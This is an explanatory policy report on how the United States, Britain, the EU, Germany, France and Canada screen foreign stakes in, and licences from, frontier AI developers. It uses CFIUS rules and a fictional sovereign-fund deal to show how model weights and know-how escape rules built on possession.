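# Reporting and Screening of Foreign Investment and Technology Licensing in Frontier AI Developers

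## What a foreign party can obtain from an AI developer

Foreign investment screening is a government's review of a foreign purchase of a domestic company, or of a stake in one, to decide whether to allow it. Some countries have screened investment since the 1960s, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, dates the surge in legislation to 2016 and after. More than half of its 37 member countries have had a mechanism covering several sectors only since 2018; fewer than a third had one a decade earlier. Controls on the export of technology are a separate body of law and apply to what leaves the country, regardless of who owns the company that sends it.

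Both are now relevant to frontier AI developers, also called labs, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American examples, and Moonshot AI is a Chinese one. A lab uses many chips, but much of its value is in intangible assets: source code, training methods, staff knowledge and, above all, model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

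A foreign party can obtain shares in an AI developer, a licence to use its technology, a copy of its model weights, or the use of computing power, which here includes querying a model that runs on someone else's machines. One contract may provide all four, but government controls on one do not automatically apply to the others.

### Shares and the rights that come with them

A share gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value, and any further rights depend on the terms. Voting rights let the holder take part in electing directors and approving mergers. A board seat lets the holder's nominee attend board meetings and vote on the company's decisions. A board observer attends the same meetings and usually receives the same papers, but cannot vote. Information rights oblige the company to send the holder accounts, forecasts or other reports. An investor needs votes or a board seat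 to steer a lab, but may learn just as much about it through an observer.

Foreign governments back some of the investors in American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Qatari and Omani state funds bought stakes in xAI in December 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

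Such stakes need not bring control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from Anthropic's revised prospectus that the seven co-founders vote a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so an investor who bought every ordinary share would still hold only 49.9%. A separate trust elects and removes a majority of the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports from an earlier copy of the filing that strategic partners have a class of shares with minimal voting rights.

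*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined the contracts behind Microsoft's investment in OpenAI ($13.75 billion by public reports) and those of Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion) in Anthropic. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, according to press reports cited by the staff. Yet the partnerships, to varying degrees, gave the investors consultation rights, access to intellectual property connected with the labs' leading models, and data on how those models performed. They could also let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. The staff noted that an investor might use what it learned to build competing models.

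All three investors are American, the study concerned competition rather than security, and the terms differed between partnerships. Regulators can still learn from the contracts that a shareholder without a vote may still be able to find out a lot about a developer.

### Licences, weights and rented machines

A technology licence permits the holder to use a model, source code or a training method within any limits the contract sets on territory, purpose, duration and resale. Labs routinely license models to other firms, which build them into search engines, programming tools and cloud services.

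A foreign party can obtain a licence to use a model without obtaining its weights, for example by querying it under contract, and can obtain the weights without a licence by stealing them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, but someone who downloads them does not necessarily get the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

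Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model serves users, notes that the holder can also reuse the model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of new examples), or sell access to it in competition with the developer, all at negligible marginal cost. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, many safeguards are in the weights, and researchers have shown that relatively few examples are enough to remove them while the model keeps its full capabilities.

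A party that obtains a model's weights avoids the cost of developing the model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps. RAND, an American research institute, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work for this reason. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more careful statement by Nevo and colleagues that in some cases, though not all, whoever acquires the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. A large model still needs many advanced chips to run, and a copy does not improve when the developer trains a successor.

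A foreign party can benefit from computing power without obtaining a model. A company with remote access rents chips in someone else's data centre and can train its own model on them without ever receiving them. In the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites Moonshot AI, which the White House says trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

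Hosted access gives a foreign party the least. The user sends questions over the internet and receives answers, while the developer keeps the weights and can close the account. But a user who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

### Why copying defeats rules built on possession

Most controls on foreign access are designed for assets that are in one place and have one holder. A factory fits this description well. It stays where it is when it is sold, and a government that later objects to the sale can order the buyer to sell it. A chip fits less well because it can leave the country, but customs officers can inspect the shipment, and the exporter no longer has the chip once it is shipped.

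A model with two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fills four terabytes when stored at two bytes per parameter. That parameter count is one of the thresholds in draft export rules that China published in October 2026. The weights fit on a single disk and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second network link in under an hour. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact.

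The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only partly reassuring, because copying the weights does not remove the owner's copy and may leave no trace beyond a line in a log.

A model can also leave a country without passing through customs, so lawmakers have to decide which event counts as an export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes of the Chinese draft that the moment of export is hard to fix because a model, unlike a gallium ingot, is not a physical item. The interim registration duty that China imposed alongside the draft applies when a technology is assigned or licensed abroad, or when its ownership or control passes to a foreign party. These legal events produce contracts that officials can ask to see, whereas a file transfer without a contract leaves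 no such record.

The hardest problem is recovering model weights. Observers can easily verify that a buyer has given up a factory, but a party that wipes a disk of weights in front of witnesses proves only that the one disk is empty, because inspectors cannot check copies they do not know exist. An order to unwind a deal, the backstop of investment screening, can therefore recover shares and premises while the former partner keeps the model. For this reason, controls on weights have to apply before a copy leaves the developer.

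A partial safeguard is to let the foreign party run the weights inside sealed sections of the hardware, where it cannot read them. *AI Security Priorities* warns that even the most advanced current systems of this kind depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who breaks any one of them can expose the weights. *CloakLM* argues that a model is also harder to protect while serving users than during training, because the same unchanged files sit for long periods on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places. Protection is harder still when the suspected party is the operator, because the machines are in its own building.

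Tacit know-how is the part of a lab's knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which training recipes fail at scale, or when to abandon a run that looks healthy. Unlike weights, it cannot be copied in an hour. It moves with people, through a job offer, a secondment or a long visit. The exchange of engineers in the FTC study is one such channel. The recipients need skill and chips of their own to use it. Over several years, know-how may be worth more than weights, because weights let a holder run one model, while experienced engineers can build the next one. For both weights and know-how, a government that orders a company to sell its shares cannot undo a transfer that has already happened.

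### The three instruments and the direction of the deal

Governments use three kinds of instrument to oversee these deals. *Prior approval* rules bar a deal from closing, or let a government block it, until officials have reviewed it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is the best-known body that does such reviews. An *after-the-fact report* is a filing made once a deal has closed, to record it rather than to seek permission. A *sector list* is a legal list of sensitive activities, and foreigners who buy into a listed activity must notify the government or obtain clearance. Countries combine the three, most often by using a list to decide who must seek approval.

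UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, notes that some countries rely on a general national-security clause in their investment law, which is enough to reject an unwanted investor in any industry. This approach is older than listing the activities subject to review. A general clause can cover businesses its drafters never imagined, but it leaves investors unsure whether it applies to them. A list gives investors more certainty, but it covers an AI lab only if its drafters described what the lab does.

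Approval seldom comes with conditions. According to OECD figures for 2022, Germany and the United Kingdom each cleared 98% of screened deals without conditions, Italy 92% and Spain 86%. France is the exception, with conditions on 44% of deals in 2023. The OECD warns that the regimes differ too much in design for direct comparison. The conditions, which lawyers call a mitigation agreement, can limit the investor's votes or its access to technology. For a stake in an AI lab, they may matter more than whether the deal is approved.

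Requiring approval beforehand has a greater advantage over requiring a report afterward for model weights than for shares. A government that learns of a share purchase a month late can still force a sale, but by then it could not reverse a transfer of weights abroad.

The instruments also differ in which flows they cover. Inbound rules cover foreign investment in domestic companies. Outbound investment rules cover what a country's own investors may fund abroad; a US programme of this kind prohibits some investments in AI, chips and quantum technology in countries of concern and requires notice of others. Export controls and technology licensing rules cover technology sent abroad, so they can apply to a lab that sends its weights abroad without selling any shares. A lab can also sell a stake to a foreign fund without sending any technology abroad.

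### The example deal

The following fictional deal combines these channels, and later sections test its parts against the laws of particular countries. A state-owned fund pays $2 billion for 4% of an American lab, valuing the lab at $50 billion. The fund's home country gets no exemption under any of the rules discussed. The fund's shares carry no votes, but it may send an observer to board meetings. An affiliate of the fund takes a licence to the lab's model and runs a copy of the weights in a data centre in the fund's home country. The affiliate also rents out chips in that data centre to third parties, including a Chinese company.

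| Part of the deal | Who receives it | What the recipient can do | What the recipient lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in non-voting shares | The fund | Gain if the lab grows | Votes |
| Board observer seat | The fund | Attend meetings and read board papers | A say in decisions |
| Licence to the model | The affiliate | Use the model within the contract's terms | Lawful use beyond those terms |
| Copy of the weights | The affiliate | Run and alter the model on its own machines | Later models, and the know-how to train them |
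| Rented chips | Third parties, including the Chinese company | Train or run models of their own | The chips themselves, and any right to the lab's model |

In February 2026 HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI and become a significant minority shareholder. Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment* reports that the two companies had already agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centre capacity together and to deploy xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia. Qatar's state fund and MGX joined the same funding round, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI has since merged with SpaceX, a rocket company, and HUMAIN's holding has become SpaceX shares.

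A lab can deploy a model in a country without handing over its weights by serving users there from machines it controls. The example deal is the harder case, in which the affiliate holds a copy of the weights. It also involves a Chinese tenant who owns no part of the lab, signs no agreement with it, and may be unknown to its lawyers.

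## How the United States reviews a foreign stake before it closes

CFIUS has authority over the share purchase in the example deal but not over the licence as such, because Congress dropped a clause on technology licences from the 2018 law that widened the committee's powers. Nine departments and White House offices sit on CFIUS, and the Treasury chairs it. They review only a deal's effect on national security.

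For most deals, the parties choose whether to file with CFIUS. Many do because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor," which means CFIUS and the president will not reopen it unless, for instance, the parties misstated something important or later broke a condition. CFIUS can review an unfiled deal even after it closes.

### Control, and the smaller stakes that count

CFIUS reviews deals involving a foreign person. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign government-controlled transaction* (2014), the term includes foreign nationals, governments and companies, and any entity that one of them controls or could control. A Delaware company wholly owned by a foreign state is therefore a foreign person.

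Control has no percentage threshold. *Control*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines it as the power to decide important matters for a company, by any means and whether or not the holder uses that power. Those matters include selling the company's main tangible or intangible assets, ending its significant contracts, setting its policy on non-public technical information, and dismissing staff who have access to critical technology.

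The official examples show that a small stake can give an investor control. A foreign fund with 7% of a company's votes controls it if the fund can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and ordinary minority protections does not have control, and neither does one with 20% that has irrevocably agreed to stay passive. At a lab, the right to cancel a large computing contract might do more to give an investor control than several billion dollars of shares.

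CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, whatever the business makes. It can review a smaller stake only if the investor gets certain rights and the business is of a sensitive kind that Treasury calls a TID US business, for technology, infrastructure and data. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, such a business makes, designs or tests at least one critical technology, performs a listed function for critical infrastructure, or keeps sensitive personal data on US citizens.

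A stake in a TID business that falls short of control is a "covered investment", under the rule in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, if it gives the foreign investor any one of these:

- access to the business's material non-public technical information;
- a board seat, an observer seat, or the right to nominate a director;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure.

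The rule has no minimum size, so a 0.1% holding with an observer seat qualifies. A 15% holding with none of these rights qualifies only if it amounts to control.

Treasury limits "material non-public technical information" to information about critical infrastructure and information needed to make or develop critical technologies. The term excludes financial results. A board observer seat counts regardless of what the board discusses.

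CFIUS can also review rights that a foreign investor gains after buying its stake. CustomsMobile's *Title 31*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, gives the example of a foreign company that buys 10% of a TID business with no special rights. The business later enlarges its board and lets the company appoint a director. CFIUS can review that change even though no shares were transferred.

Investors from a few "excepted" states, which CFIUS names on its website, are exempt from the covered-investment rules if they pass tests on where they are based and who sits on their boards. CFIUS can still review deals that give them control.

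### When the parties must file

Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the deal meets either the government-stake test or the export-licence test.

The government-stake test applies when a foreign person acquires 25% or more of the votes in a TID business, and the governments of a single foreign state hold 49% or more of the votes in that foreign person. eCFR's *Substantial interest* sets both thresholds in votes, so non-voting shares don't count toward them.

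Indirect holdings count toward a foreign state's interest. Suppose a state owns 75% of company B, which owns part of company A, and A is buying 30% of a TID business. If B owns 51% of A, B is A's parent, and Treasury treats a parent's holding as 100%. The state then has a 75% interest in A, and the parties must file. If B owns only 49% of A, the state's interest is 0.75 × 0.49 = 36.75%, which is below the 49% threshold. For a fund run by a general partner, only the state's share in the general partner counts, so a state can supply nearly all of the fund's money and still stay below 49%.

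The export-licence test requires the parties to file when the business makes, designs or develops a critical technology and would need a US licence to export it to the investor. The test applies even if no export is planned, and it treats the investor as an end user in its home country. The same test applies to anyone who holds 25% or more of the votes in the direct investor, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's summary of the rule. In one official example, a company from country F buys an American manufacturer, and a national of country G owns 25% of the buyer. Exports to F need no licence but exports to G do, so the parties must file. Most licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without an individual licence, do not remove the duty to file.

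This test replaced a list of industries. Treasury removed the list in September 2020, as it explained in the Federal Register, the government's journal of new rules, but the regulation still contains two examples that rely on it. One closely resembles the example deal. In it, a foreign company buys 4% of a firm that makes a critical technology and gets an observer seat, but need not file because the firm does not make the technology specifically for a listed industry. Because that reasoning relies on the removed list, the example is no longer a safe guide.

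An investment fund with an American general partner can fall outside both tests if its foreign limited partners, who put in money but do not manage the fund, get neither control nor access to technical information. A limited partner that gets such access must file for its own indirect stake, even when the fund does not have to.

### A model on no control list

Treasury defines critical technologies using export control lists. These technologies include munitions, nuclear equipment, certain pathogens and toxins, and emerging technologies that the government controls under a 2018 export law. They also include items on the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps, if the government controls them for reasons such as national security or regional stability. In its annual report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS calls the export regulations the most reliable and accurate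 means of identifying critical technologies.

A lab could therefore build the most capable model in the world, sell a foreign investor an observer seat, and have no duty to tell CFIUS, because its weights and methods are not on any list (see the section on model weights). But one critical technology is enough to make a lab a TID business, so a lab that designs its own advanced chips may qualify because of the chips.

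This dependence makes some sense. If a lab may lawfully send its technology to an investor without asking anyone, it would be odd to make the lab ask before the investor sits in on board meetings. An export lawyer can also apply the test before the parties sign. But export lists take time to amend, and they cover specific items, while a board observer also learns about unreleased models, failed training runs, security weaknesses, and which engineers the company is afraid of losing.

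The parties check the technology against the lists in effect on the earliest of several dates, such as the date they sign a binding agreement. If the government adds a model to the lists between signing and closing, the parties need not file, but CFIUS may still treat the deal as a covered investment.

Holding sensitive personal data can make a lab a TID business, whatever the export lists contain. The official examples of businesses that hold such data include a credit agency with consumer reports on more than a million people and a medical device maker that collects health information on its five million customers through a contractor. A lab with a popular chatbot may hold comparable data, since people describe their illnesses to chatbots, but many chat logs will fit none of the categories the regulations list. If some do fit, CFIUS can review a small foreign stake with an observer seat,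 and a state-controlled buyer of 25% of the votes must file. The export-licence test still does not apply, because personal data is not a critical technology. If a sovereign fund takes 4%, the data therefore gives CFIUS the authority to review the deal but does not require anyone to report it.

The case is harder when BIS sends a single company an is-informed letter, notifying it that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. On the wording of the regulations, the letter alone would probably not make a filing mandatory, because the export-licence test requires both that the item be a critical technology and that its export to the investor need a licence. The letter creates the need for a licence, but it does not put the item on the Commerce Control List. If the model was already a critical technology and previously needed no licence for export to the investor's country, the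 letter could make the filing mandatory. The investor's lawyers might not know about the letter unless the lab told them.

### The example deal with and without the observer seat

The fund is a foreign person, and its home country has no exemption. It does not control the lab, because it has no votes or vetoes and its observer cannot make decisions. The government-stake test does not apply either. The state owns the whole fund, which exceeds the test's 49% threshold, but the fund acquires none of the lab's votes, and the test requires 25%. Even if the shares carried votes, $2 billion would buy only 4% of a lab worth $50 billion.

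The rest depends on what the lab makes and what data it keeps.

| The lab's position | 4% with an observer seat | 4% in shares alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has a critical technology that needs a licence for the fund's country | Covered investment; filing mandatory | Outside CFIUS's authority, unless the investment gives access to technical information |
| Has a critical technology that needs no licence for that country | Covered investment; filing voluntary | Outside, with the same exception |
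| Has sensitive personal data but no critical technology | Covered investment; filing voluntary | Outside |
| Has neither, and no listed infrastructure | Outside | Outside |

The exception in the last column matters because the fund's affiliate also receives a copy of the weights. If the weights are a critical technology, a licence negotiated together with the share purchase looks like access to technical information, and CFIUS could treat the investment as covered on that ground. The parties might reply that the access comes from the licence, not the investment, and that the licensee is a different company.

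If the weights are not on any list, CFIUS cannot make that argument, because the regulations tie technical information to critical technologies or infrastructure. The fund could then take the whole deal outside CFIUS's authority by giving up its observer seat, which lets it read board papers, even though its affiliate would keep a complete copy of the model. CFIUS would have only the clause that lets it review arrangements designed to evade its rules, and giving up a right to simplify a deal is not obviously evasion.

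If the fund later asked for the seat back, the change in its rights would bring the deal into scope, provided the lab was a TID business.

### The timetable and the 2025 caseload

Parties who file choose between a declaration and a notice. A declaration is a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form. In that last case, parties with a duty to file may close, but without a safe harbor.

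A notice is a fuller filing, and CFIUS normally comments on a draft first. Once it accepts the notice, it has 45 days for a review and, if needed, 45 more for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that would give a foreign government control goes to investigation unless officials determine that it will not impair national security. CFIUS can clear a deal with or without conditions. If conditions would not resolve its concerns, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and can block the deal or order a sale. Without a refiling, the process takes at most 120 days from acceptance. Parties who run short of time can ask to withdraw and refile, which starts the review again.

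CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, 140 declarations and 207 notices, according to the report it announced on 7 August 2026 (CFIUS 2026). It cleared 92 of the declarations (66%), asked for a full notice on 36, and reached no conclusion on 11; the parties withdrew the remaining one. The parties stated that 51 of the declarations were mandatory. CFIUS investigated 114 of the notices and cleared 15 after a mitigation agreement, and the president blocked two deals.

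CFIUS cleared 67% of the year's deals within the 30-day assessment or the first 45-day review. Cases that went to investigation took a median of 91 days. Both figures exclude the days when CFIUS's deadlines were paused because Congress had not funded the government. Those days totaled more than 120, as long as the full timetable.

The 347 filings covered fewer deals because some parties filed twice. A commentary in the National Law Review subtracts the 36 declarations that led to a request for a notice and the 37 notices that parties refiled within the year, leaving about 274 deals, compared with 269 in 2024. It also notes that the share of declarations cleared fell from 78% in 2024 to 66%, and suggests that either filers used declarations for harder cases or CFIUS became stricter. It calls 140 declarations the highest total since 2021, but the committee's table lists 154 for 2022.

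The report does not show how many of the American companies were AI developers. CFIUS sorts them by standard industry codes, and its tables include no code for AI. A lab might appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research.

### What is known about the stakes in American labs

The Gulf investors' stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are minority holdings. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, has invested in Anthropic. SoftBank is a private-sector company, so the government-stake test is unlikely to apply to it. The export-licence test could apply to any of these investors, whatever the size of its stake, if the stake came with one of the covered rights.

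The government-stake test is very hard to meet at Anthropic because the co-founders' special share carries more votes than all other shares combined. A foreign state would have to buy just over half of the remaining votes to reach 25% of the total.

The size of a stake is often public, but the rights that matter to CFIUS are usually in private agreements. With limited exceptions, the committee must also keep confidential the fact that parties have filed. If there is no news of a review of one of these stakes, the committee may have cleared it, the case may be pending, or the parties may not have filed. The law does require the president to announce a presidential order.

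The country tables in the CFIUS report show no filing by an Omani investor in 2023, 2024 or 2025, although Oman's fund bought into xAI in December 2024. The fund may have had no duty to file, because its shares came without the relevant rights or because xAI's technology needed no licence. Alternatively, it may have invested through a vehicle in another country, or it may have made a filing that the tables would omit because CFIUS judged the deal to be outside its authority.

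For the other countries, the tables give only totals across all industries. In 2025, investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices and 6 declarations, those from Singapore filed 10 and 13, and those from Japan filed 23 and 18. HUMAIN's investment in xAI came after the period the report covers.

### Faster clearance for known investors

On 21 February 2025 the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, which committed the government to welcoming foreign capital while strengthening CFIUS against new threats. It directed officials to create a fast track for investment from allies and partners. Treasury responded that year with the Known Investor pilot, in which it collects detailed information from foreign investors before they file a particular deal. The programme is expected to open to the public in the first quarter of 2027, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq that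 attributes the date to Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security.

The policy also aims to reduce CFIUS's reliance on mitigation agreements. The National Law Review commentary reports that CFIUS used them for 23% of notices in 2022, 21% in 2023, 9.6% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025. The 2025 figure includes refiled notices, which the 2024 figure leaves out. Without the 37 notices that parties refiled within the year, the 2025 share is 15 of 170, or almost 9%, so most of the fall came before the policy existed.

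The case for a fast track is strongest for funds that invest often. Investors from the United Arab Emirates accounted for 61 notices in three years, some of them refilings. Officials need to know who owns and directs the investor and what ties it has to other countries, and most of a large state fund's answers will be the same each time. A lab raising money may also prefer an investor who can pay at once over one who must wait 45 or 90 days for clearance. CFIUS would gain too, since it reported considerable staff shortages in 2025.

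But a known investor can still bring a dangerous deal. In the example deal, the fund might answer every question about itself fully and honestly, while the risk came from its affiliate's data centre and the Chinese company renting chips there. CFIUS does consider whether a deal could help technology reach third parties unconnected with the buyer, but officials relying on a year-old file about the fund would miss a tenant who signed last month. The safe harbor makes this worse, because a quick clearance is as hard to reopen as a slow one.

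CFIUS can already waive the mandatory filing under the government-stake test for a state investor that has a history of cooperation and shows that no foreign government directs its investments. It granted no such waiver in 2025. Treasury's description of the pilot includes no change to the tests for a mandatory filing. A fund buying 4% of a lab whose model is not on any list would therefore still have no duty to file, and the pilot would speed up the review only if the fund filed voluntarily.

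## Lists of sensitive sectors in Britain, the European Union and Canada

CFIUS takes its critical technologies from export control lists, while Britain and the EU countries name sensitive activities directly in their investment laws, and Canada is preparing to do the same. The British, German and French lists all include some form of artificial intelligence, but those entries date from 2018 to 2021, before most people had used a general-purpose language model.

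### A description, a threshold and a duty to wait

A sector list pairs a legal description of an activity with an ownership threshold. A buyer whose purchase meets both must notify the government and wait for clearance, and the law penalizes buyers who close without it.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government when it gains control of a company of a kind listed in the UK Government's regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021). For this purpose, a buyer gains control when its holding rises above 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes, or when it gains enough votes to pass or block some class of shareholder resolution. The duty applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

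A purchase that closes without approval is void, so in law the shares never changed hands. The buyer also risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. French law also voids purchases made without a required authorisation.

Voiding a purchase returns the shares but does not undo what the buyer has learned. German law partly addresses this problem. Between signing and clearance, the seller of a business in a listed sector may not let the buyer vote and may not disclose certain security-relevant information about the business. Breaking either rule can be a crime. A lab that showed its training methods to a buyer in that period could commit an offence even if the ministry later cleared the deal.

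### The British definition and its planned replacement

The British list came into force on 4 January 2022 and covers 17 areas of the economy. Its AI schedule defines artificial intelligence as technology that lets a device or program perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of a specific objective. The schedule covers a company only if it researches, develops or produces something that uses AI for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

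It is arguable whether this covers a developer of general-purpose language models. A lab that sells a version of its model for finding flaws in software is covered, because that is cyber security. A lab that sells a chatbot and leaves the uses to its customers could argue that it develops the model for none of the three purposes, and perhaps that a general-purpose model has no "specific objective". Officials could answer that a model able to recognise people in photographs is technology for identifying them. A cautious buyer would notify anyway, because failing to notify when required makes the purchase void.

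The government proposed a new definition in July 2025. The draft removed companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes, and added companies that develop AI if the work creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or results in technology that consumers cannot obtain. Of the 41 respondents to the consultation, 25 commented on the AI schedule. Some thought the definition was still too broad and asked for a computing-power threshold, or an exemption for firms that license someone else's AI without developing it further. Others wanted to limit the part on testing to sensitive work such as safety and security tests of frontier models.

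The UK government replied on 12 March 2026 in the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The main part of the schedule will cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. The government will exclude firms that use licensed third-party AI, firms that use non-consumer AI for routine business, and certain routine modifications and tests. It did not adopt a computing threshold.

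The new wording would clearly cover a developer of language models, because it creates AI systems, whatever its customers do with the model. But the government can change the list only through secondary legislation, which ministers said they would bring to Parliament later in 2026. The official copy of the regulations showed no amendments on 21 May, and in July the law firm Hill Dickinson's note *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act* still described the changes as upcoming. The 2021 wording governs a deal until amending regulations take effect.

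The changes may barely alter the caseload. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, cites a government estimate from the consultation stage that the whole package would lead to between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year. The government received 1,143 notifications across all sectors in 2024–25, according to its annual report, so the package would add about 3% at most.

### The European Union's minimum, and the German and French lists

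EU member countries, rather than the EU itself, screen investments under their own laws. All 27 now have a screening regime, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). Cyprus was the last to adopt one, in April 2026. The EU's 2019 regulation set up a system for exchanging information about cases and named AI only among the factors a country may consider.

A new law, Regulation 2026/1386, goes further. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026), the European Parliament approved the text on 19 May 2026, the Council adopted it on 8 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) explains that the regulation entered into force on 16 July but applies only from 17 January 2028. A deal that closes in 2027 will still fall under national law as it then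 stands.

From 2028 every EU member country must require prior authorisation for foreign investment in a common minimum set of sectors, including semiconductors, quantum technology, artificial intelligence and goods with both civil and military uses. The artificial intelligence heading covers developers of language models, but the detailed entry may be narrower, and 27 legislatures or ministries must then fit it into existing lists. Countries may also add sectors beyond the minimum. Each country will still make its own screening decisions, and A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* (2026) forecasts that substantial differences between countries will remain.

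Two other changes affect AI developers. The new rules cover non-EU investors that buy through an EU subsidiary, a route that National Law Review's *Harmonised, But Not Uniform* (2026) calls a significant loophole in the old system. Member countries must also be able to examine deals that nobody notified. According to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026), that power will last for at least 15 months after closing and in some cases up to five years.

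Germany has had an AI entry since 2021. It covers developers and manufacturers of goods that use AI to solve specific application problems, can optimise their own algorithms, and can be used to automatically carry out cyberattacks, imitate people to spread targeted disinformation, or analyse speech, biometric data or movements for surveillance of a kind suited to internal repression. An investor from outside the EU and its close trading partners must notify the economy ministry once it reaches 20% of the votes. The ministry can also review investments in businesses outside the listed sectors once the investor reaches 25%.

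Language models come closer to meeting the German definition than the British one, because the German wording depends on what a product can do rather than what it is for, and almost any language model can imitate a person in writing. Whether the German definition covers them is still open to argument. The product must also be able to optimise its own algorithms, which a model whose weights stay fixed after training arguably cannot do, and a general-purpose model does not obviously solve "specific application problems".

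France named AI as a critical technology in a ministerial order of December 2019. Foreign investment in a company that researches or develops a critical technology needs authorisation only if the company intends the technology for one of the sensitive activities listed elsewhere in the code, such as defence or the operation of vital infrastructure. A lab that builds a model for the armed forces is clearly covered. A lab that sells only a writing assistant to the public is arguably not, but few large labs turn down government customers, and a single contract for a sensitive activity could bring such a lab under the requirement. A non-EU investor needs authorisation when it gains control of the company or passes 25% of the votes, or 10% if the company is publicly traded.

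### Canada's list, still unpublished

Canada has not yet published a list of sensitive sectors and relies on a general power. Under the Investment Canada Act, the government can review any investment by a non-Canadian on national security grounds, including a minority stake, and can block or unwind it, according to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment Law & National Security*. Investors must notify the government only when they set up a new Canadian business or acquire control of an existing one, according to Mondaq's *Investment Canada Act Notification Requirements For Foreign Investors*. The law presumes that a holder of at least a third of the votes has control unless the holder can show otherwise. In most deals, investors can give notice up to 30 days after closing.

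Parliament amended the Act in 2024, and the first changes took effect on 3 September. The minister can now extend a review without a formal cabinet order, accept binding undertakings from the investor (the Canadian form of mitigation agreement), and impose interim conditions during the review. BLG, a Canadian law firm, cites a ban on transferring sensitive assets or intellectual property as an example of an interim condition.

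For an AI lab, that may be the most useful power in the Act, because an order made on the first day could prevent the investor from obtaining the weights until officials reach a decision. A notice that arrives 30 days after closing may come too late to prevent the transfer.

The amendments not yet in force would fill that gap by requiring investors in listed sectors to notify the government before closing. *Canada introduces tougher security reviews of foreign investments* (2024) quotes a government statement that officials would get "earlier visibility" of investments that could give a foreigner access to sensitive assets, intellectual property or trade secrets. BLG describes the trigger as access to material non-public technical information, access to assets, or governance rights. Mondaq's *Competition/Antitrust & Foreign Investment Outlook 2026* adds that the duty will cover non-passive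 minority stakes, whatever the investor's nationality.

Regulations must still define the sectors and the rights. Cassels, another Canadian firm, expected a draft for consultation in autumn 2026 and entry into force in early 2027, with a minimum penalty of $500,000 for failing to file. As of 22 November the government had not published the list of sectors, according to Blakes' *Le Plan pour un Canada plus fort* (2026). BLG expects the list to include AI. Blakes suggests that the government's existing list of sensitive technologies is a guide to what the new list will cover.

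Canada conducts few full national security reviews, but they often end in negotiated terms. Blakes counts 76 since the 2020–21 financial year, across all industries. Of the 16 in 2024–25, six ended with undertakings, although the express power to accept them took effect only in September 2024. BLG counts 30 extended reviews in the same year, averaging 102 days. The firms may be counting different stages, since the Canadian regulations distinguish a minister's notice that a review may follow from the order that starts one.

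| Rule | Wording on AI | Is a developer of general-purpose models covered? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 regulations | AI for identification or tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security | Arguable | In force since January 2022 |
| Britain, March 2026 plan | Companies that create or modify AI systems | Yes | Announced; needs secondary legislation |
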